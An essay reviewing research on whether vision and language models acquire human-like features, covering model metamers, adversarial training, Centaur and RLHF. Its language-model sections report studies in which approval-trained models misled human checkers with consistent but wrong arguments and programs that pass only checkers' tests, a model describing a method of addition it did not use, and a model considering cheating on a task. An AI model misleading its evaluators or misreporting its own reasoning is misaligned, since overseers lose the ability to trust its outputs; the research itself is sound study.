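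Poor matching doesn't explain the failures. The metamers' activations usually correlated almost perfectly with the originals' activations, and the small differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise. Training on labels doesn't explain the failures either, because four networks that learned without labels, by producing similar activations for different crops of the same picture, also had late-layer metamers that people could hardly recognise.

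### What changes when the training changes

Training on restyled images, which raises shape bias, is the clearest case of an odd error becoming rarer while the measured difference remains. Feather and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet trained this way and found that people recognised their metamers no better than those of ordinary networks. The study could have missed a small gain, since recognition was already near chance in the last layers and only 21 people took part. But if the training had replaced the network's features with human ones, the gain should have been large.

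Adversarial training did much better. Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained image classifiers, and people recognised the metamers of every one significantly better than those of an ordinary network. To check whether any distortion of the training images would help, they also trained networks on random changes of the same size, which did not help in the same way. Adversarial training also helped most of the speech networks. It helped more when the training altered the network's internal map of how loud each frequency is over time than when it altered the raw sound.

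Even so, people found late-layer metamers from every network much harder to recognise than natural images or sounds. The test probably also makes the networks look more human-like than they are, because people can often beat chance on a badly distorted picture when they have only 16 icons to choose from.

The table summarises how each change affected the metamers.

| Change to the network | Effect on the network's behaviour | Effect on people's recognition of late-layer metamers |
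|---|---|---|
| Training on restyled photographs | Relies less on texture | No detectable change |
| Training without labels | Learns without human categories | Still close to chance |
| Larger training sets | Copes better with unusual images | Still poor |
| Random changes to training images | Gains little resistance to attacks | Much less benefit than adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Resists attacks | Clear improvement, but far from natural images |
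| Smoothing images before shrinking them inside the network | Resists attacks somewhat better | Better in the middle layers, little change at the end |

People may recognise metamers of adversarially trained networks more easily simply because those metamers are smoother. To test this, Feather and colleagues added a penalty for roughness while making metamers of an ordinary AlexNet. People recognised these better than AlexNet's unsmoothed metamers, but not as well as those of the adversarially trained network.

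The improvement appeared in deep layers before the final classifier. Changing the last layer alone could not have produced it, because a layer's metamers don't depend on what the network does after that layer. Adversarial training therefore changes the features themselves and doesn't just hide them, though they still differ a good deal from human ones.

### Scores that did not predict recognition

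If robustness to attacks were a good sign of human-like features, the most robust networks should have the most recognisable metamers. Across 26 visual networks, Feather and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between robustness and metamer recognisability, but nearly all of it came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks alone, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

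One modified version of AlexNet smoothed its internal images before shrinking them, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. Another began with fixed filters and random noise modelled on the primary visual cortex. The two resisted adversarial attacks about equally well, and better than ordinary AlexNet, but people recognised the first network's metamers much more often than the second's.

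Networks that better predicted brain responses also didn't reliably produce metamers that people recognised better. For four visual areas, Feather and colleagues compared how well a layer of each network predicted neural responses with how well people recognised metamers from that layer. None of the correlations was significant after they corrected for testing several areas. Measurement noise doesn't explain this, since it would have allowed a correlation as high as 0.92 in the area most closely tied to object recognition. The correlation was −0.06 in the auditory cortex as a whole.

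A network's performance on unusual images, such as silhouettes and line drawings, was also a poor predictor of metamer recognition, with correlations of −0.16 and −0.17 on two common tests. Improving a network on any of these scores therefore wouldn't show whether its invariances had become more human.

The best predictor of whether people recognised a network's metamers was whether other networks did. Other networks generally could not recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, and across 219 layers of visual networks, human and machine recognition were positively correlated. Much of what the metamer test detects is therefore specific to a single trained network. Adversarial examples, by contrast, often fool separately trained networks. Networks thus seem to differ from people in at least two ways: many networks detect patterns that people do not, and individual networks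 have invariances that people and other networks lack.

A sceptic could reply that individual people may have odd invariances of their own. Nobody can check, because making a metamer requires full access to a system's internal responses, which nobody has for a human brain. Feather and colleagues answer that recognition does not require such invariances, since adversarial training and smoothing reduce them considerably in models. This shows that a recogniser can do without many of them, but not how many of them people have.

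### Attacks that also change people's answers

The best evidence that training makes features more human comes from attacks on robust networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested whether altered images that change a robust network's answer also change people's answers.

Gaziv and colleagues used four versions of ResNet-50. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training against changes of size 1, 3 and 10 respectively, measured as before by total distance. They used each network to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal, with changes of up to size 30 in the main comparisons. That is fairly small, since two random ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart and people can still recognise a photograph after random noise of size 30. But a change of that size is clearly visible, because if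 it were spread evenly over the image, it would move each value by about 20 steps on a 255-step brightness scale.

The 119 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the nine animals. Changes generated using the ordinary network barely affected their choices. With changes of size 30 generated using the network trained at size 3, about 90 percent of their answers no longer named the original animal. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Elsayed and colleagues had found a much smaller effect, with images shown for about 63 milliseconds.

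Image changes made using the network could also steer people towards a chosen animal. People picked the intended animal about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent expected by chance. To check that this wasn't easy to do, Gaziv and colleagues also blended each photograph with a real picture of the target animal, but blending had no effect within the same limit on total change. Steering also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, with a success rate of 55 percent.

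These results are hard to explain if adversarial training only hides odd features. An attack on a network exploits whatever most efficiently changes its answer. Attacks on the ordinary network made changes that people barely noticed, but attacks on the robust network also changed people's answers. The robust network and people must therefore share at least the features that those attacks altered.

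However, changes typically had to be about twice as large for people as for a separately trained network of the same design to disrupt their answers equally often. So at some sizes of change, the robust network switches its answer on many images where most people keep theirs. These are still alien errors, although a person would see the picture starting to turn into something else and might find the mistake understandable.

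More adversarial training did not keep improving the match. The network trained at size 1 was less like people than the one trained at size 3, and training at size 10 brought no clear further gain. This fits Feather and colleagues' finding that, among adversarially trained networks, the amount of robustness only weakly predicts whether people will recognise a network's metamers.

### How both results can be true

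The metamer and attack experiments partly concern the same kind of network, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with perturbations of size 3. Their results seem to disagree because attacks test whether people are sensitive to the changes that affect the network most, while metamers test whether the network is insensitive to anything people need. Metamers do this by keeping the network's activations fixed while letting everything else about the image vary.

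Suppose people recognise a turtle by its shell, head, legs and overall outline, but a robust network uses only the pattern on the shell. An attack on the network has to change the shell, and people will notice. A metamer has to keep the pattern, but the rest of the picture can be noise, so people may not be able to tell what it is. The network would seem very human when attacked and much less human when judged by its metamers, even though people also use the one feature it relies on.

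If this is right, the network still differs from people after adversarial training mostly because it lacks some human features, and less because it has extra ones. Missing features are less worrying than extra ones, but they can still cause mistakes. For example, the turtle network would confidently label a shell-patterned cushion a turtle.

The attack results don't completely rule out extra features. An attacker who can change an image only slightly will make the changes that have the most effect, so the attack might hardly alter a non-human feature with a small weight. Such a feature can still affect decisions when the human feature is weak, as the earlier example of shape outweighing texture showed. Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that their networks find every small change that would alter what people see.

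### What the 2025 studies add

Work since 2025 has mostly supported the main 2023 findings and located the remaining differences more precisely. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which applies the method to networks that process graphs, describes adversarial training as the most helpful of the changes Feather and colleagues tried, and likewise reports that none closed the gap.

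Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looked for invariances in a different way. They started from an image that strongly excites one unit of the network, such as the output unit for "cup", and searched for images that excite the unit about as strongly but differ as much as possible from the first image at a chosen layer. Their search method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, doesn't use gradients. It makes images with a generator trained on natural pictures, keeps the better ones and varies them.

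The resulting images depended on where the researchers measured the difference. When they pushed for differences in the pixels, mostly brightness and contrast changed. When they did so in the middle layers, texture changed, and in the deep layers, pose changed. They showed the images to 25 people and to other networks, which had to choose among 12 categories.

When the differences were in the pixels, people recognised images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 more easily than those from the ordinary one, as the metamer experiments would suggest. When the differences were in the deep layers, recognition fell substantially for the robust network and rose for the ordinary one, removing much of the robust network's advantage. Tausani and colleagues conclude that this kind of adversarial training brings the network closer to people at the level of pixels but does not make its high-level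 invariances easier for people to understand.

One would expect this if a training penalty mainly fixes what it measures. Adversarial training constrains how the network responds to small changes in pixel values, but puts much less constraint on which poses or arrangements of parts it treats as equivalent. The two methods are not directly comparable, though. The generator keeps the images fairly natural, while nothing keeps metamers that start from noise natural. The match was also looser, since in the pixel version the invariant images excited the robust network's units about a third less than the starting images did.

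Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, reversed the usual procedure and looked for people's metamers directly. They altered a photograph in directions supplied by an adversarially trained ResNet-50, adjusting the size of the change after each response to find where people began to notice it. They chose this network because Feather and colleagues had found that it came closest to human metamers. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early-layer features than to those based on its late-layer features. Kamao and colleagues take this to mean that the network matches people less well in its early processing. *MAME* suggests that one reason may be that the network's first filters are small and miss broad, gradual variations in the image.

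This seems at odds with the finding that late-layer metamers are the hardest to recognise, but here too the experiments measured different things. Kamao and colleagues measured whether people notice changes that the network responds to, and Feather and colleagues measured whether the network keeps the information people need to recognise an image. A late layer could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. On this reading, *MAME* agrees with the attack experiments, and the Stretch-and-Squeeze results agree with the metamer experiments. But Kamao and colleagues tested only three directions in each of three layers, so they covered a small part of what the network responds to.

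Because many invariances are peculiar to one network, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) built metamers for several networks at once in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their method adjusts an image for ten steps to match the original in one network, then for ten steps in the next, and cycles through the group for 40,000 steps. The image has to match the original in every network, so it can't depend on invariances that only one of them has.

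For groups of convolutional networks, this produced recognisable, natural-looking images even when the researchers matched layers about 80 percent of the way through each network, but single networks did not produce such images at that depth. Groups of transformers, a newer design, did worse. Ordinary transformers gave images that were neither natural nor recognisable, and adversarially trained ones gave natural-looking images that scored poorly on recognition.

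These scores came from other networks and automatic measures of image quality, with no human participants. This shortcut is reasonable because human and machine recognition agreed closely in 2023, but it needs checking, particularly for transformers, which the earlier work did not focus on. The results suggest that several convolutional networks together preserve most of what is needed to recognise an object, although each discards some of it. This does not make any single network more human, and people usually deploy only one.

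### Networks that judge similarity as people do

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, used more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people to measure the alignment of 491 vision models, meaning how closely each model's representations agree with people about which images are alike. They then looked at how well each model performed.

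Their theory treats learning as a conversation. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like the chair or the cup?", and the student places the object accordingly. If teacher and student disagree about a share $m$ of such questions, the teacher's answers reach the student as if through a noisy telephone line. Each answer then carries at most

$$C(m) = 1 + m\log_2 m + (1-m)\log_2(1-m)$$

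bits of useful information. The student needs at least $1/C(m)$ times as many answers as it would with perfect agreement. That is about 1.9 times as many when $m$ is 0.1, and 8.4 times as many when it is 0.3. At 0.5 the answers are worthless. Beyond that they become useful again, because a student that knows the teacher is usually wrong by its own lights can reverse the answers. So the theory predicts a U-shape, in which models that agree with people either very much or very little learn from few examples better than those in between.

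Sucholutsky and Griffiths found this pattern. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of difficult images for the five models with the highest alignment, the five closest to the average and the five with the lowest. They measured alignment in three ways, and the table uses the measure that correlated most strongly with performance.

| Test images | Highest alignment | Average alignment | Lowest alignment |
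|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that usually fool models (ImageNet-A) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The most human-like models were the most robust, which supports the view that human-like representations reduce real errors. But the table also shows that the least human-like models did much better than the average ones. The BEiT family of transformers had very low alignment but still learned well from few examples. So a model can evidently behave well even if people would find its representations strange.

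There are two reasons to be cautious. First, the theory's account of the left side of the U requires models that disagree with people on more than half of such questions, and it isn't clear that any of the 491 models do. The models with low alignment may instead have useful features that people don't share. Second, the models were not trained on human similarity judgments, so the comparison shows that alignment and robustness tend to go together, but not whether making a model more aligned would make it more robust.

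Muttenthaler and colleagues ran the missing experiment with AligNet, which trains vision models on simulated human similarity judgments. In a version of the work published in *Nature* in November 2025, they compared the same models before and after that training, so the gains on ImageNet-A are much better evidence of a causal effect.

The representations changed too. The models' similarity structures were quite different before the human-like training and much more alike afterwards. Pictures of the same basic kind of thing moved closer together, pictures from the same broad category moved somewhat closer, and pictures from different broad categories moved apart. One model had placed lizards near plants, and after the training they were near other animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues report such changes in several layers, so the training did more than adjust the final output.

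When a trained model disagreed with a comparison model that relied more on superficial style, every participant in that study agreed with the trained model more often. Human-like training therefore changed what the representations emphasise, which counts against the idea that it only hides differences.

However, the new arrangement does not show whether the models detect different patterns or only weigh the old ones differently. ImageNet-A doesn't settle this, because its images are unaltered photographs, not ones built to exploit a particular model. A metamer test would be more informative, because if the training replaced features that don't depend on an animal's form, people should recognise the trained model's metamers better than the original model's.

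### Larger networks without a human-like penalty

Odd errors can also become rarer without a training penalty for differing from humans, as the nearly human shape bias of the very large ViT-22B suggests. Shape bias is therefore weak evidence of human-like features, because a network can improve on the shape-bias test by learning more from ordinary data.

Linsley and colleagues found contrary evidence when they compared attacks on networks with maps of which parts of an image matter to people. More accurate networks were harder to fool, but the changes that did fool them made less sense to people.

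Feather and colleagues found something similar for metamers. Networks trained on larger datasets coped better with unusual images, but people still struggled to recognise these networks' late-layer metamers. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large text-and-image model from Google, matched human similarity judgments about as well as the better ordinary vision models, or slightly better, but clearly less well than models trained to match those judgments.

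These measurements come from different networks, so they can't show that shape bias, attack locations and metamers diverge within one model as it grows. They suggest that size removes some visible errors without making the network's features more like people's. There is much better evidence that adversarial training changes the features, because it improves the metamers and makes attacks meaningful to people. There is no comparable evidence about what inside ViT-22B caused its high shape bias.

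## The same question in language models

Image classifiers need extra training to behave more like people. A language model learns to predict text written mostly by people, so its output resembles human writing from the start. This makes its non-human errors harder to notice. Anyone can see the mistake when a classifier labels a bird as a bicycle, but a reader may not know that a fluent answer to a hard question is wrong.

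Developers usually add a second stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. This is a kind of human-like regularization, but it rewards answers that people approve of, which can differ from correct answers and from the answers people would give themselves.

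### Miscounted letters and misordered decimals

The best-known alien errors of language models are mistakes on trivial questions. Chatbots that could write a competent essay also said that "strawberry" contains two Rs, or that 3.11 is greater than 3.9. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on using language models to stand in for human research subjects, attributes both mistakes to the objective of predicting the next word.

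The two mistakes probably have different immediate causes. A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, so it never receives the letters of "strawberry" one at a time. That error comes mostly from the form of the input and reveals little about the model's features. The decimal error may come from applying a human convention in the wrong place, since 3.11 does come after 3.9 in software versions and numbered book sections.

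It is hard to tell how many of these errors remain in the models of 2026. Both questions became so famous that a correct answer from a newer model proves little. Developers may have trained the model on these questions and similar ones. The model may now use a tool such as a calculator, or write out the letters or digits before it answers. Or it may have become better at handling letters and numbers in general. Only the last of these necessarily changes how the model computes an answer directly, and an outsider can rarely tell which one happened. A tester could get some idea by switching off the tools, forbidding written working and asking about unusual words.

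Research on older models suggests that some arithmetic errors had causes beyond a lack of practice. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that every language model it investigated relied on looking only one digit ahead when adding several numbers at once, regardless of the model's size or how it split numbers into tokens.

A model that writes a sum from left to right must produce the hundreds digit before the tens and units, so it has to predict whether the tens will produce a carry. When adding two numbers, the tens digits usually determine this, but if they add up to 9, the carry also depends on the units. With random digits, this happens one time in ten. With three numbers, the units can carry 0, 1 or 2, and the tens digits leave the answer undetermined two times in ten. With four numbers, it is three times in ten.

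When such a model guesses wrong, one digit of the answer is off by one. A person who forgot a carry would make the same mistake, so a teacher marking the sum would see an ordinary slip, even though the model used a method few people would choose. Results from models tested in 2025 are weak evidence of whether the heuristic persists in 2026. A model that writes out its working or calls a calculator could still have the heuristic and almost never show it.

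### Wrong answers that look like answers

Two studies from 2024 measured how errors change as developers make models larger and train them to be more helpful. Both used models that are now several generations old, so their numbers are out of date.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten came from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from the open BLOOM project. Some were "raw" models trained only to predict text, while developers had "shaped up" the others with instruction training, human feedback or output filters.

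The models did sums of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions, and carried out everyday text tasks such as rearranging a schedule. Zhou and colleagues asked every question in 15 natural phrasings and collected about 4.2 million answers. They had people estimate how hard the questions were, and used these estimates to score every question from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it.

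They sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer could be a refusal or an admission of ignorance, but raw models' avoidant answers were mostly text that did not address the question. Shaped models avoided far fewer questions and gave more wrong answers instead. GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question.

The effect is easy to miss in accuracy scores, which rose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a raw model gets 30 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and gives no usable answer to the other 50. After shaping, it gets 50 right and 45 wrong, and avoids 5. Its accuracy has risen by 20 points, but wrong answers have gone from 29 to 90 percent of its failures, so nearly all of its failures now look like answers.

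In a second study, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. Zhou and colleagues looked for a range of difficulty in which people rarely accepted a wrong answer. They found one only for easy sums and for many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. People could tell which questions were hard, but they still accepted many wrong answers to them. Most participants were not experts, and some of the questions were at graduate level.

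Training on human preferences removed most off-topic replies to plain questions, which are alien errors that anyone can spot. The trained models did worse on questions that people find hard, but none was reliable on the easy ones, except that GPT-4 was nearly perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", and then succeed when the request is "3913 + 92 =". A single wrong sum looks like a slip, but no person has that pattern of successes and failures. After this training, the sign of an alien system was in the pattern across many answers, which a user who asks one question can't see.

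This may not hold for later models. Zhou and colleagues excluded systems that use tools or elaborate reasoning, and warned that those might behave differently. In an online supplement, they collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. These examples, which they call anecdotal, show that the failures still occurred in late 2024, but not how often.

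### What training on approval does to errors

Zhou and colleagues compared finished models whose training differed in many ways. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, isolated the effect of training for human approval by testing the same model before and after that training.

One task was to answer a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for the choice. Another was to write a program that solved a difficult puzzle. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of visitors to a website where people compare chatbots. They had no comparable set of human judgments for programs, so they rewarded a program that passed the two simplest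 tests supplied with the puzzle. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in much the same way, with about 2.4 simple tests each.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to check the results. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten, and both earned more when they judged correctly. The checkers did not know which version of the model produced each answer. The training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the checkers' judgments a good deal. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training.

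| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Checkers' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

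In the first row, the checkers ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They had not become careless. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models did become correct more often, and their remaining errors fooled people much less. The change therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from extra training itself.

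Before the training, the model often defended one answer at the start of an argument and the other at the end, or supported its choice with invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and the invented evidence was relevant and sometimes included statistics. The programs it wrote before the training typically failed a checker's first test, while the later ones could pass all three to five of a checker's tests and still be wrong. In one example, the later program passed 26.8 percent of the puzzle's full set of tests and the earlier one passed 58.3 percent, but only the later one passed all of the checker's own tests. The later programs were also harder to read, so checkers had to rely more on tests.

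Arguing for one answer and concluding with the other is close to an alien error, because a competent person defending an answer would notice the contradiction. Such errors became rarer with training, but the model was wrong about as often. This is the clearest demonstration in language models that training on human judgments can remove the signs of a failure without removing the failure. The implications for features are less clear, because Wen and colleagues did not compare the model's features before and after training. The effect on programs is also partly a result of the training setup, since rewarding a model for passing two easy tests encourages programs that pass only easy tests. But the checkers wrote their own tests, which were not used in training.

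Wen and colleagues tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a decoder that reads the model's activations. Earlier researchers had built one to catch a model that they had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. It scored 99.3 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On the models trained on approval, a similar probe did little better than guessing, even after Wen and colleagues adjusted it to improve it. A model trained on approval may have no internal state that separates its sound programs from its flawed ones, or this kind of probe may look for the wrong thing.

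### Adding by one method and describing another

A language model can also produce a correct, human-looking answer through an unfamiliar process. In 2025, interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, traced how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the network and tracked how its features influenced one another to produce the answer.

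The model added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the sum through features for "something near 36" and "something near 60", and arrived at roughly 92. The other handled only the last digits, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and gave a final digit of 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but they found no sign that it had used this method.

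Their explanation is that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through separate processes. People describe carrying when they write out how they did a sum, so the model describes carrying too. Training did not require that description to match the model's computation.

The same last-digit feature was active in quite different settings, such as a table of astronomical observations where the model had to predict the minute a measurement would end, and a journal citation where the publication year followed from the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature in the citation with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to calculate.

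The method is less strange than it first sounds, since many people estimate a total and check the last digit, though usually not at the same time. Anthis and colleagues cite stranger findings, in which very small models learned to add on a clock-like number system using trigonometric identities, and medium-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by rotating them. People also give wrong accounts of how they reached a conclusion, so a mistaken explanation doesn't by itself mark a system as alien. But it does show that a model's human-sounding account of its reasoning is weak evidence that it reasons in a human way.

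### A model trained on human choices

Centaur gives the most direct test of human-like training in a language model, because it was trained on what people did in psychology experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues described it in the preprint *Centaur* (2024) and published it in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. The dataset records each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw, each choice and any feedback. Training penalised the model only for failing to predict the participants' choices. On participants it had not seen in training, Centaur predicted choices better than the models psychologists had built for particular tasks.

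Critics asked whether Centaur predicts people by doing the tasks or by finding regularities in the transcripts. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the task instructions in four experiments or replaced them with misleading ones. Centaur kept much of its accuracy without the instructions. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, gave the model little beyond the participant's earlier choices. It kept most of its accuracy on their two tasks where each trial depends on earlier ones. A person who didn't know the rules or see the options could not do these experiments.

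Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes an outside researcher who thought that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof to Centaur's makers but had not refuted the makers' wider programme. They had tested only four tasks, and Centaur still did best with the full text. The article adds that Liu and Ding did not address the original finding that Centaur also predicted choices in new scenarios. This is the best point in the makers' favour, because a pattern specific to one transcript format should help less in a new experiment.

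Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut idea more widely. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, and removed parts of the text in steps. They measured how much of a model's predictive ability was left with

$$R = \frac{\ln k - N_{\text{reduced}}}{\ln k - N_{\text{full}}}$$

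where $k$ is the number of options, $\ln k$ is the loss from pure guessing, and $N$ is the average loss with the reduced or the full text. With two options, guessing gives a loss of 0.69. If the loss is 0.50 with the full text and 0.53 without the instructions, $R$ is 0.16/0.19, or about 0.84. A value below zero means that the model did worse than guessing. The table averages eight of their models over 27 experiments.

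| What the text still contained | Predictive ability left ($R$) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| A minimal instruction, the layout and the choices, with what participants saw and the feedback replaced by phrases like "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| A minimal instruction and the choices | −0.26 |

Instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found, but the content of the trials mattered a lot. A participant's earlier choices were enough on Xie and Zhu's sequential tasks, but not on average. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models rely mostly on what the participants saw and were told.

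The negative scores may partly reflect unfamiliar input rather than missing information, because the models had never been given text with the content blanked out. Oh and Gobet's second test avoids this problem by shuffling the order of earlier trials. In a task where people judged unrelated triplets of objects, shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions. It did change them in a task where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer, so the models had learned to use order where it carried information.

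The strong version of the shortcut charge therefore looks wrong, at least for models of this kind. But a model can use all the right information and still process it differently from people. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur reads the start of a story about someone in an experiment and predicts how it continues, but never takes part in the experiment itself. On this view, all 160 experiments are the same task, which would explain why the instructions matter so little. A person who read a long transcript of someone else's choices could also work out most of the rules without being told them.

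*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar point about a two-step task. A participant chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to a particular second stage but sometimes leads to the other, and then chooses again for a reward. A good planner keeps track of how likely each first choice is to lead to each second stage. Centaur reproduces people's imperfect choices in this task, including the structure of their mistakes, but the paper objects that the model has no explicit representation of those probabilities. This objection is based on the network's design. Centaur could have learned to represent the probabilities in its activations, and only examining the activations could show whether it did.

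Centaur's behaviour gives more tangible signs of a difference. When Centaur predicts a person's next choice, its input includes everything that person has done so far, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect later ones. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports tests in which Centaur acted as the participant and its own choices became part of its input. One task tested whether it would adapt when the rewards switched without warning, and in some runs it never did. Another tested whether it would explore more when it had many rounds left in which to use what it learned, as people do. Centaur struggled to reproduce this, although it predicted people's choices in the task about as well as a specialised model did. Critics quoted by the journalist Cathleen O'Grady (2025) also noted that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and responds with superhuman reaction times.

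Centaur is therefore a fairly clean example of human-like training that succeeded on what it measured. It was trained to predict a real person's next choice from that person's history, and on that measure it looks human. Its oddities appeared on other tests, and they included successes that no person could match, which a tester looking only for mistakes would miss.

Centaur's makers have mostly promoted it as an aid to building theories, which does not require it to work like a mind. In one case they found choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple theory did not, and used them to improve the theory. The revised theory, in which people combine several rules of thumb, explained the data better. Oh and Gobet accept this sort of use. They say such models estimate how much of people's behaviour anyone could predict, but explain nothing about how people produce a choice.

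They also found limits to that use. On the experiments in the training set, models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter one. On eighteen new experiments, the larger models were clearly better, and only three of the fourteen models trained on human choices beat the best model without that training. The trained models' ability to imitate people thus carried over only partly to kinds of experiment outside the training data.

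### Simulated people and the variety of real ones

Anthis and colleagues, who discuss Centaur as a promising result, use "alienness" for cases where a model superficially matches human behaviour but works by mechanisms unlike ours. This definition covers residual divergence, since a model can meet it without ever making an alien error.

Most of their evidence comes from simulations that resemble people only in broad outline. Given personality questionnaires, language models reproduce broad patterns but do worse on individual questions, and one study found much stronger correlations between personality traits than real people show. In another study's game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives that number, plus 20 more for asking for exactly one point less than the opponent. The models nearly always asked for 19 or 20, while people's answers varied much more, with a median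 of 17. Anthis and colleagues class the models' narrow range of answers as a lack of diversity, which they treat separately from alienness.

A single simulated player who asks for 19 behaves like an ordinary person, so a tester would notice something odd only after seeing many players do the same. As with the sums that Zhou and colleagues studied, the evidence is in the distribution of answers.

Training for helpfulness may add to the problem. Anthis and colleagues argue that assistants become more agreeable and compliant than people usually are, and that instruction training can make errors harder to identify because it rewards confidence. Oh and Gobet report a 2026 finding by Binz and colleagues that such later training makes models behave less like people, across model families, sizes and training objectives. For this reason, Oh and Gobet built on models that had not had this training.

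That finding complicates step 3 of the argument, which treats human-like training as a single thing. Training a model on human approval appears to make its wrong answers look better to people, so it can seem more human to its users even as its choices become less human by a psychologist's measure. Training on people's actual choices, as with Centaur, does make a model's choices more like theirs.

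### What shared text may give a model

The case against hidden alien features is stronger for language models than for image classifiers, because language models' training data contain human concepts, not just labelled pictures. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith argued that a model trained on so much human writing probably has human-like representations available, and that later training can build its behaviour out of them. He contrasted this with evolution, which could not directly give animals the goal of spreading their genes because they had no concept of it. Carlsmith was discussing a model's motives, but his reasoning applies at least as well to the features it uses to answer questions.

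Carlsmith also gave evidence on the other side. In 2025, OpenAI released written reasoning in which one of its models kept returning to meaningless phrases such as "disclaim marinade" while considering whether to cheat on a task. This shows that signs of alienness can still be plainly visible. Carlsmith was unsure how to interpret such passages, and argued that anyone who counts them as evidence should also count the many occasions when a model behaves sensibly.

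The researchers who traced Claude's addition found several cases that support the optimistic view. In one, the model reached its answer through steps a doctor would recognise. The researchers described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered with visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active, although the word was not in the question. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits a rival diagnosis that it had also represented.

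Some of its errors had recognisable causes too. Asked to name a paper by a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he had not written. The researchers found that features for "can't answer" are active by default, and that features for familiar names and topics suppress them. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, although the model lacked information about his papers. People make a very similar error when they mistake familiarity for knowledge. This human-looking error therefore seems to have had a fairly human-looking cause, which the argument that training hides alien features would not predict on its own.

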